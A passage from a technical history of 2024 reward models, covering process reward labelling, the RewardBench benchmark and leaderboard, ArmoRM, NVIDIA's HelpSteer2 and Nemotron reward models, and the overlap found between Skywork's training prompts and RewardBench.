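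Soft labels depend less on a single lucky continuation, but eight samples give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 0.375, the standard error is 0.17. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a later method that varies the number of continuations, starting with 6 and allowing up to 32.

A step's label can also depend on the completer. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to human ones, and that a completer did worse when its training data left out the questions it had to complete. Their best-known accuracy figure, 86%, comes from 160 hand-checked GSM8K steps, with Llama 2 70B as the completer and four continuations per step. The training set used the much smaller Llemma-7B with eight continuations per step, and most of its solutions were to the harder MATH problems, so its labels were probably less accurate.

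In OmegaPRM, a single continuation that reaches the right answer by luck can send the search into the wrong half of a solution, and the rest of that search then misses the first error. To reduce such mistakes, Luo and colleagues left out questions that were very easy or very hard for the model, but they did not measure how much label noise remained. The Qwen team later measured it and filtered out labels that did not match a language-model judge's.

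*VeriGate* (2026) links imperfect step labels to over-optimisation when a process reward model is used to train a policy. Monte Carlo labelling also requires a known answer for every problem, which rules out most open-ended tasks. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on process reward models still focused mostly on formal reasoning in 2026.

### What developers could download by late 2024

The two main datasets of labelled reasoning steps, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, were both public. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists PRM800K under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The Math-Shepherd team's Mistral-based reward model was also available.

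In November 2024, RLHFlow, an open-source project for training with reward models, released two process reward models, *RLHFlow/Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data* and *RLHFlow/Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Deepseek-Data*. Both were fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B on solutions labelled with Math-Shepherd's method. A Mistral model wrote the solutions for the first, and a DeepSeek model wrote those for the second.

| Release | Size | Source of step labels |
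|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions | Human annotators |
| Math-Shepherd | 440,000 labelled solutions | Monte Carlo, Llemma-7B as completer |
| RLHFlow, two models | 8 billion weights each | Monte Carlo, Mistral or DeepSeek solutions |

Skywork's o1 Open series also includes two process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, both built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. Their model cards give the licence as "other", and PromptLayer's *Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B* identifies it as the Skywork Community License. RLHFlow's card lists no licence, although Meta's Llama 3.1 licence covers the base model. The first open implementation of OmegaPRM on this list is ModalMinds' *MM-PRM*, which appeared in 2025 and handles problems with images.

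RLHFlow also tested its reward models on solutions from both policies. The table shows the percentage of MATH problems solved when choosing from 1,024 solutions.

| Method of choosing | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 36.8 | 57.4 |
| Outcome reward model, same policy's solutions | 43.6 | 52.4 |
| Process reward model, same policy's solutions | 46.3 | 58.1 |
| Process reward model, Mistral solutions | 46.3 | 56.9 |

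The process reward model beat voting by 9.5 points when the policy was Mistral, but by only 0.7 points when it was DeepSeek, a stronger policy. With DeepSeek, the reward model trained on Mistral's solutions did slightly worse than voting. A developer who downloaded one of these models to use with a different policy could therefore get worse results than from voting, which requires no reward model.

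## March to October 2024: RewardBench, ArmoRM and the first Nemotron reward models

On 20 March 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched RewardBench, which made reward models easier to compare by providing a fixed set of test pairs, shared evaluation code and a public leaderboard. Two teams near the top of the leaderboard that year trained reward models on ratings of separate qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. A team from two American universities built ArmoRM, and a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA built the Nemotron reward models.

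### The test pairs

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released *RewardBench*, a set of 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. They looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a factual error. On older test sets, disagreement among annotators limits accuracy to 60–70%.

| Category | Items | Chosen response | Rejected response |
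|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger chatbot, or rated 9 or 10 out of 10 | From a weaker chatbot, or rated 1 to 5 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction, or rated 7 or 8 | Reads well but misses the instruction, or rated 5 or 6 |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a correct maths solution | Code with a bug or a wrong maths solution |

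Most Chat Hard items come from LLMBar, a test built to fool language models that act as judges. In its largest part, the rejected response answers a slightly different prompt, so it can be as polished as the chosen one. The Reasoning category has 984 coding pairs in six programming languages and 447 maths pairs from PRM800K. In each maths pair, a person wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a reward model might tell them apart partly by style.

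Each category's score is the percentage of items the model gets right, except that maths and code count equally within Reasoning. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four category scores. Because the categories differ in size, one Chat item affects the overall score about five and a half times as much as one coding item.

RewardBench has a fifth category, Prior Sets, with about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. The averages at launch weighted all five categories equally. By June, the leaderboard counted Prior Sets at half weight, and NVIDIA left it out.

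### What the leaderboard changed

Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), the launch announcement, covered more than 30 models and listed these five as the best.

| Model at launch | Average | Chat Hard | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 81.5 | 59.0 | 71.4 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | 77.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 75.8 | 65.2 | 50.3 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 74.7 | 43.5 | 68.6 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-8x7B-DPO | 73.9 | 62.3 | 52.7 |

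Only the two Starling models were built as reward models. The other three are chatbots trained with DPO, and Ai2 tested them as implicit reward models. These three did well on the new categories but little better than chance on the older human preference data.

The results by category also showed faults that would not be visible in a single accuracy figure. On two of the LLMBar parts, Starling-RM-7B-alpha chose the right response only 31% and 24% of the time, much worse than guessing. UltraRM correctly preferred a refusal in only 18% of the pairs with dangerous requests, but correctly preferred an answer in 95% of the pairs with harmless requests that sounded harmful. Alibaba's chatbot Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, scoring 93% and 42%. A developer could see from these figures what kind of training data was missing.

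The RewardBench leaderboard grew to more than 80 models by June and more than 140 by October. Developers could also tune their models for the benchmark. NVIDIA, for example, used RewardBench to choose between saved versions of its models, which makes its reported scores somewhat optimistic. By October the best models scored about 94, which left little room to distinguish between them. Malik and colleagues later built RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark on which models score about 20 points lower on average. Lambert and colleagues had left open whether a high score on the original predicts a better policy, and called testing this "a crucial next step".

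### How ArmoRM works

Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). The model predicts 19 ratings for each response and combines them into one score. They wanted people to be able to see what makes up a score. They also objected to turning ratings into preference pairs, because a pair rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

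The model's main part, or backbone, is an existing scalar reward model that several of the same researchers had helped to build from Llama 3 8B with the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze its weights and used only the vector it computes at the end of the response. A new linear layer turns this 4,096-entry vector into 19 attribute scores. The team fitted the layer's roughly 78,000 weights by linear regression on a CPU.

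The ratings came from eight datasets and were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Human annotators rated five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity, in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. GPT-4 rated another five in UltraFeedback. Five more attributes concern code, one concerns safety and three are overall grades. Most responses had ratings for only some attributes, so the regression ignored missing ratings.

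A second small network, the gating network, sets how much each attribute counts. It takes the backbone's vector at the end of the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Safety can therefore count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. The team trained this network with the Bradley-Terry loss on more than 970,000 preference pairs from ten datasets, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

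Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative would have passed this bias on to the total. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute. If $r_i$ is the score for attribute $i$, $g_i(x)$ its weight for prompt $x$ and $\lambda_i$ the size of the correction, the final score is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\left(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\right)$$

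The team chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected attribute had no rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback.

The following invented example has three attributes. Response A is long and helpful but slightly unsafe, and response B is short and safe. The correction for verbosity itself is 1, which removes that attribute.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
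| A, predicted scores | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B, predicted scores | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Correction λ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A, corrected | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0 |
| B, corrected | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0 |

For a cooking question, the gating network might give weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A then narrowly beats B, by 0.51 to 0.48. Without the correction, A would have won by 0.89 to 0.65. If a risky request produced the same attribute scores, the weights might be 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, and B would win by 0.70 to 0.47.

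The correction removes the correlation only on average and only for text like UltraFeedback's, so a preference for length can remain elsewhere. It also relies on ArmoRM's own prediction of how verbose a response is rather than on a word count.

### ArmoRM's results and reuse

The table compares ArmoRM with its own backbone and with GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. The overall score counts Prior Sets at half weight.

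| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Its backbone, with the original single score | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |

ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher than its backbone on RewardBench, with most of the gain in Chat Hard and Reasoning. Wang, Xiong and colleagues attributed the gain to the design, but they did not compare it with a single new output layer trained on the same pairs, so some of the gain may come from the data. The Reasoning score is the hardest to interpret because about 80,000 of the gating network's pairs came from PRM800K, which also supplied RewardBench's maths pairs.

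Other researchers soon used ArmoRM to label training data. In one experiment, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) generated two responses to each prompt and combined two ArmoRM attributes to decide which was better. It then graded the trained policies on five ArmoRM attributes, three of which it had not used in training. All five scores come from the same frozen backbone, so this test would miss any error that the attributes share.

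*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) describes a program that rewrites text to protect privacy and uses ArmoRM to score candidate rewrites. The researchers chose ArmoRM for its strong results and modular design, which allows control over separate objectives, although the search uses only a reward score for each candidate.

### HelpSteer2 and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward

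NVIDIA trained its reward models on *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a small, carefully checked dataset with two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. NVIDIA avoided responses from GPT-4 because providers of commercial models forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. It could therefore release the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use.

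About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three people rating each response. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final data. The rise came partly from clearer instructions and partly from filtering, in which the team kept only the three closest ratings for each response and discarded about half of all annotations. Kappa for coherence and complexity reached only 0.43.

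The effort led to good results on RewardBench. The team trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on four public datasets and left the Prior Sets category out of the average score.

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 73.9 |
| The first HelpSteer | 66.1 |

Anthropic's dataset has more than 160,000 comparisons, about 15 times as many as HelpSteer2.

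Nemotron-4-340B-Reward uses the same data with a much larger base model. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the model's final layer predicts the five attributes, and a weighted sum of these gives the reward. NVIDIA argued that this kind of regression separates helpfulness from length better than training on pairs does. The company released the model under its own licence, which allows commercial use, and used the model to filter and rank machine-written training data.

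The model scored 92.0 on RewardBench, the highest result at the time. Based on the published category scores, its lead over ArmoRM depends on how much weight Prior Sets gets.

| Weight of Prior Sets | ArmoRM | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the other categories, as at launch | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| Half | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| None | 90.8 | 92.0 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues gave sound reasons for leaving out Prior Sets. The category favours models trained on the same older datasets, and its labels seem to contain many errors. Still, a model with 8 billion weights scored within about a point of one with 340 billion, and under RewardBench's original scoring rule the smaller model was slightly ahead.

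NVIDIA chose the weights in its sum by searching for the best RewardBench score. For the Llama 3 70B version, they were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The search probably couldn't overfit much, because it adjusted only five numbers. But when NVIDIA used this model to train policies, it dropped complexity and verbosity from the sum, so the training reward differed from the one that produced the benchmark score.

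### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

NVIDIA had favoured regression based on comparisons between models trained on different data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. While rating the HelpSteer2 responses, the annotators had also marked which response in each pair was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team could therefore train both kinds of reward model on judgements of the same responses, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

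The team trained the Bradley-Terry and regression models on closely but not exactly matched data. For Bradley-Terry training, it removed pairs on which annotators disagreed or had no overall preference, leaving 6,766 pairs. The regression training data also included responses from many of the removed pairs.

The team tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, $m$, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better:

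$$\text{margin loss} = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_r-r_c+m}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{scaled loss} = m\,\log\left(1+e^{\,r_r-r_c}\right)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0, the rejected one scores 1.0, and annotators rated the chosen one much better. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31. The margin loss is 2.13, a heavy penalty given that the model already ranks the pair correctly. The scaled loss is 0.94, the same as counting the pair three times.

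| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, or about nine pairs if the difference is spread evenly over the benchmark. The team concluded that the choice between the two methods matters little, as long as training uses all the information in the annotations.

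The team got better results by first training a model to predict helpfulness ratings and then continuing with the scaled loss on the preferences. When it repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings instead, the score stayed at about 93, so the preferences seem to add information that the ratings lack. In almost half of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

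The last 0.4 points came from extrapolation, which pushes the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage. The team searched for the best distance in steps as small as 0.01, so some of this gain may come from tuning to the benchmark. The resulting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, had the highest score on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024. It outputs a single number, with no attribute scores.

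Its nearest rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8 overall and was well ahead on Chat Hard, with 91.4 against 85.7. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues traced that lead to the benchmark's labels. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts of Chat Hard labelled by people, but NVIDIA's model trailed by 11 to 19 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4, which make up 39% of the category. The team suspected that Skywork's model had learned to predict GPT-4's choices because its training data included GPT-4 judgements. The RewardBench maintainers had also found 42 HelpSteer2 prompts that shared wording with the benchmark. Removing them lowered the NVIDIA model's score before extrapolation from 93.7 to 93.3.

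### Training a policy with the new reward model

The team then used its reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. It tested the result mainly on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The team also reported results on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length.

| Training method | Reward model (RewardBench score) | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
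|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| DPO, scaled loss | None | 52.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer2 (88.8) | 49.3 | 38.2 |
| PPO | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (94.1) | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| REINFORCE | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (94.1) | 85.0 | 57.6 |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. NVIDIA's version samples four responses to each prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other three. For example, rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 become 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67.

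With PPO, the reward model that scored higher on RewardBench produced the better policy, while the other left the policy worse on Arena Hard than before. Switching from PPO to REINFORCE added 26 points, compared with 9 from changing the reward model. With the same reward model, which scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the policy reached 59 under PPO and 85 under REINFORCE, so the reward model's score alone could not have predicted the result. The two algorithms did not have equal resources, however, because REINFORCE sampled four times as many responses per training step.

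The Arena Hard score of 85.0 was the highest at the time, ahead of GPT-4o at 79.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.2. The trained policy's answers were 27% longer than the original model's, but it also improved on the length-controlled test, which suggests that length was not the only reason for the improvement. Scores on tests of knowledge, maths and coding changed little. NVIDIA warned that GPT-4 Turbo is probably weaker than the best models it was judging and may grade them badly.

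### Do attribute scores explain a reward?

Attribute scores explain only the last step of the calculation. In ArmoRM, the weighted attribute scores add up exactly to the total, so a user can see that helpfulness contributed 0.49 of response A's 0.51 in the cooking example. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a score that is 60% due to length, which a user could then correct. But the helpfulness score of 0.90 comes from a network with 8 billion weights, and ArmoRM doesn't show which parts of the response led to it.

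The names of the attributes can also mislead. ArmoRM has one helpfulness score that imitates human annotators and another that imitates GPT-4. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so a model can hardly learn to distinguish them. When attributes overlap this much, very different weights can produce almost the same ranking, and a large weight doesn't prove that an attribute matters. NVIDIA's search gave complexity a larger weight than coherence. But the team also had a language model classify the annotators' written reasons for their preferences, and 30% of the reasons mentioned coherence while 8% mentioned complexity.

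Wang, Bukharin and colleagues still recommend regression models for filtering training data, because a predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. Their Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. They recommend the Bradley-Terry model for training policies, however, because it is more accurate.

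The ArmoRM team measured accuracy but did not test whether people could use the attributes to find mistakes. One direct test would be to add a factual error to a response and check whether the correctness score falls while the other scores stay the same.

*reward-lens* (2026) measures the layer at which the score gap between a better and a worse response first reaches half its final size. In a Skywork reward model the same size as ArmoRM, this happened about 90% of the way through the network for every quality tested. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, which the researchers attributed to its multi-attribute design. The backbone was frozen before the attributes were added, so that design can affect only how ArmoRM computes scores from the backbone's vectors. The two models' backbones were also trained differently, which could account for some of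 the difference.

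## September to October 2024: Skywork-Reward and the overlap with RewardBench

In September 2024, two models from the Chinese company Skywork took first and third place on the RewardBench leaderboard. According to Skywork's model card, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5. Both are scalar reward models based on chatbots from Google and Meta, respectively. Skywork released the training pairs as well as the weights, so outsiders could search the data. By October, the RewardBench team had found that thousands of the training prompts shared wording with the benchmark.

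### Choosing 80,000 public pairs

In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe how they collected about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and kept 81,973 of them.

| Source | Pairs kept | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | Prompts and responses written by Llama models | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Rejected responses that read well but contain specific errors | GPT-4 |
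| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Pairs with different helpfulness ratings | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Adversarial prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer | People |

ArmoRM had scored five responses to each Magpie prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. Skywork averaged the two scores in each pair and ranked the pairs by that average. It kept the top 30% of the maths pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of the other pairs. Half of the Magpie pairs it kept were about maths.

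ArmoRM often gave higher scores to responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to those from two 70-billion-parameter ones. The Skywork team suspected a bias in ArmoRM, so it subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70-billion-parameter model. Skywork then kept only 42 of the small model's 98,000 pairs. The subtraction changed which pairs were kept, but it could not correct a pair in which ArmoRM had scored the worse response higher.

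For WildGuardMix, the team first trained a reward model on the other sources. This model already handled ordinary safety prompts well, so the team used only the adversarial ones. Training on all the adversarial pairs improved safety but hurt general accuracy more, so the team kept only the pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly. Because the Bradley-Terry loss produces the largest gradients on wrongly ranked pairs, this filter removed the examples that would have changed the model most.

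To test the selection, Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models on the full 378,000 pairs and on Preference 700K, an older public mixture that includes UltraFeedback and Anthropic's comparisons.

| Training data | 8B, overall | 8B, Chat Hard | 27B, overall | 27B, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9 | 67.3 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| All 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 84.5 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
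| Selected 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of sources. Filtering added 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger one. Almost all of the gain from changing sources was in Chat Hard, and much of it may be because Chat Hard's polished but wrong responses resemble those in OffsetBias.

### Eight loss functions

The team also trained the 27B model with eight losses. In the table, $d$ is the chosen score minus the rejected score, $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins, and $m$, $T$ and $\gamma$ are settings.

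| Loss | Formula | Overall | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | $\log(1+e^{-d/T})$ | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Focal | $-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$ | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Focal with a penalty for near-ties | Focal loss with an extra factor | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,m-d)$ | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Tempered logarithm | Bradley-Terry with a differently curved logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 |
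| Margin squared error | $(d-m)^2$ | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Cross-entropy | $\log(1+e^{-r_c})+\log(1+e^{r_r})$ | 87.6 | 74.9 |

Liu and colleagues did not explain why the plain Bradley-Terry loss performed best, but the formulas may explain why the two weakest alternatives did badly. Margin squared error penalizes gaps larger than the target margin $m$. With $m=1$, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a wrongly ranked pair with a gap of −1. The Bradley-Terry losses for these pairs are 0.05 and 1.31.

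The cross-entropy loss consists of the two terms that Yuan and colleagues had added for Eurus-RM-7B, which push the rejected response's score below zero even if the response is good. This suits safety pairs, in which one response is usually unacceptable, and the loss produced the highest Safety score of the eight losses, 94.0. In ordinary chat, though, the rejected response is often only slightly worse than the chosen one.

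The other losses scored within a point of Bradley-Terry. Its lead over the temperature version is especially hard to interpret, because a model can cancel out a temperature by multiplying all its scores by $T$. The two versions still differed by 1.5 points on Chat, or about five of the category's 358 items. The experiment gives developers little reason to use a more complicated loss, but it doesn't show that the plain one is reliably better. Skywork did not test the scaled loss that had worked best for NVIDIA.

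### Finding the shared prompts

Nathan Lambert, the first author of RewardBench, reported the overlap on GitHub (as natolambert) in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* and included the script he had used. The script lists the n-grams in each prompt, which are sequences of 7 to 13 consecutive words, and counts those that a training prompt and a benchmark prompt share. A single shared n-gram is enough for a match.

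The count also indicates how much text two prompts share. An unbroken run of $L$ shared words, with $L$ at least 13, contains

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1)=7L-63$$

such sequences. Lambert's strongest example, a long prompt for a guessing game about the user's personality, has a count of 2,128, which corresponds to a run of 313 words. Two role-playing prompts have counts of 350 and 294, or runs of 59 and 51 words. Matches this long are almost certainly copies. A match of only seven words may be a stock phrase, particularly in maths problems.

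| Part of RewardBench | Items | Items with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (math-prm) | 447 | 233 |
| Code, six languages | 984 | 297 |
| Everything else | 1,554 | 143 |
| Total | 2,985 | 673 |

The script matched 44 to 53 of the 164 items in each programming language. The six coding sets contain versions of the same problems, so the 297 matches probably represent about 50 different problems. Another 63 matches were requests that a model should refuse because they are dangerous or offensive.

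In the training data, 5,402 prompts matched, and 4,957 of these came from one dataset, magpie-ultra. The data company Argilla had made it with Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, Meta's largest open model at the time.

### Why nobody expected generated prompts to match

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make training prompts without starting examples. A chatbot's input normally contains the user's question between two markers, one that opens the user's turn and one that closes it. If the input stops after the opening marker, the model continues the text by writing a question. The same model then answers it. Repeating this with random sampling produces millions of different questions.

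Older methods often started from seed questions, which could bring benchmark prompts into the data. Magpie uses none, and Lambert wrote that he "would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated". His newsletter, Interconnects, featured both Magpie and magpie-ultra without warning about overlap.

Lambert suggests that Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the prompts, and the model reproduced them. RewardBench took many of its prompts from older public collections. Some of its LLMBar prompts, for example, came from Alpaca, a popular training set. A prompt could therefore have ended up in both Llama's training data and RewardBench without anyone at Meta using RewardBench. Outsiders cannot confirm this because Llama's training data is unpublished.

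Xu and colleagues had suggested that models keep an "implicit memorization" of the kinds of instructions they were trained on, but left the question open. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on OLMo 2 13B, an Ai2 model with public training data. They generated a million samples by giving the model only the opening markers, then searched the training set for the closest match to each. Many samples were nearly identical to training examples. Questions were more likely to reappear if the training data contained several versions of them.

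RewardBench's maths and coding problems come from MATH and HumanEval, which also appear in other training sets. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists overlaps between NuminaMath and MATH and between Evol-CodeAlpaca and HumanEval. Such overlap could explain why almost four-fifths of the matched RewardBench items were maths or code.

Barbero and colleagues also found that comparing strings of text missed at least nine in ten of the near-copies they detected by comparing meaning. In one case, OLMo reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed most of the multiple-choice options. The two texts scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but 0.699 for similarity of spelling, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Lambert's script is more sensitive than the spelling measure because it needs only seven matching words, but it would still miss a thorough paraphrase.

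### The response and the new scores

Lambert published the overlapping prompts and a cleaned copy of the dataset, and added a leaderboard flag for models known to have trained on the original. Skywork renamed the original dataset v0.1 and released v0.2 without the 4,957 matching magpie-ultra pairs. It recommends the v0.2 data and models for anyone who evaluates on RewardBench. The retrained models scored higher overall.

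| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, v0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| 8B, v0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |

The new 27B score put Skywork back in first place, just ahead of NVIDIA's 94.1. Scores in Reasoning, the category with the most matches, improved for both models.

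Training on benchmark questions together with their answers usually raises scores. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained partly on six reasoning benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on them than a model trained on clean data. But Lambert's script compared only prompts. Llama wrote the responses in the magpie-ultra pairs and ArmoRM labelled them, and they differed from the responses in RewardBench. Seeing a question in training does not show a model which piece of code in the benchmark has the bug.

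Preference 700K provides further evidence that shared prompts alone do little to raise scores. It matched 800 RewardBench items, more than Skywork's 673, but the models trained on it scored only 86.9 and 88.1. Nectar, the dataset behind Starling, matched 381.

The comparison between v0.1 and v0.2 is not a clean experiment. Skywork reported one retrained model of each size and used a validation set to decide when to stop training, so chance or the stopping point could account for a half-point difference. Liu and colleagues suggested that the removed pairs may have reflected preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. In v0.2, 445 training prompts still matched 460 benchmark items. When the team removed those prompts too, the scores hardly changed. Removing prompts from the training data could not undo anything the base models had already learned from them.

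RewardBench 2 offers a separate check because about 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues found that v0.1 scored higher than v0.2 on this benchmark, with 75.8 against 75.3 for the 27B models and 73.1 against 71.8 for the 8B models. If the overlap had inflated the original v0.1 scores, v0.1 should have fallen behind here, so the overlap seems to have done little to raise Skywork's scores. The small gains after cleaning also did not carry over to the new benchmark.

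### Fitting the benchmark without copying it

A developer can also fit a benchmark by choosing training data that suits it. According to Skywork's model card, the WildGuardMix filter improved Safety while largely preserving performance in RewardBench's other three main categories. This suggests RewardBench scores influenced the selection, although the technical report mentions an internal validation set. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang, a developer of the rival HelpSteer datasets, argued that the episode showed Skywork's skill at selecting data for a popular benchmark. Wang also pointed out that flagging models with known overlap gives developers a reason to hide their training data.

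After Liu and colleagues filtered their data further and added 20,000 pairs they had previously discarded, their 27B model scored 96.8 on RewardBench. They did not release the model, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

Some of RewardBench's maths pairs can be ranked without checking the maths. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". To compare three preference datasets, the same paper trains Llama 3.3 70B on each and tests the resulting models on two newer benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

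| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM's preference data | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

Skywork's data came last on both. NVIDIA ran the comparison and its own dataset won, but the result fits the suspicion that the data Skywork selected suited RewardBench particularly well. *RM-Bench* (2024) also takes its maths and coding prompts from MATH and HumanEvalPack, so any benefit from having seen those problems should have carried over.

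### A leaderboard of relatives

Other developers quickly adopted the 80,000 pairs. Skywork's list of the top 12 models in October 2024 included five of its own and at least three others, URM, GPM and MetaMetrics-RM, that had used its data. Liu and colleagues reported that by mid-2025, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had been trained on very similar data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

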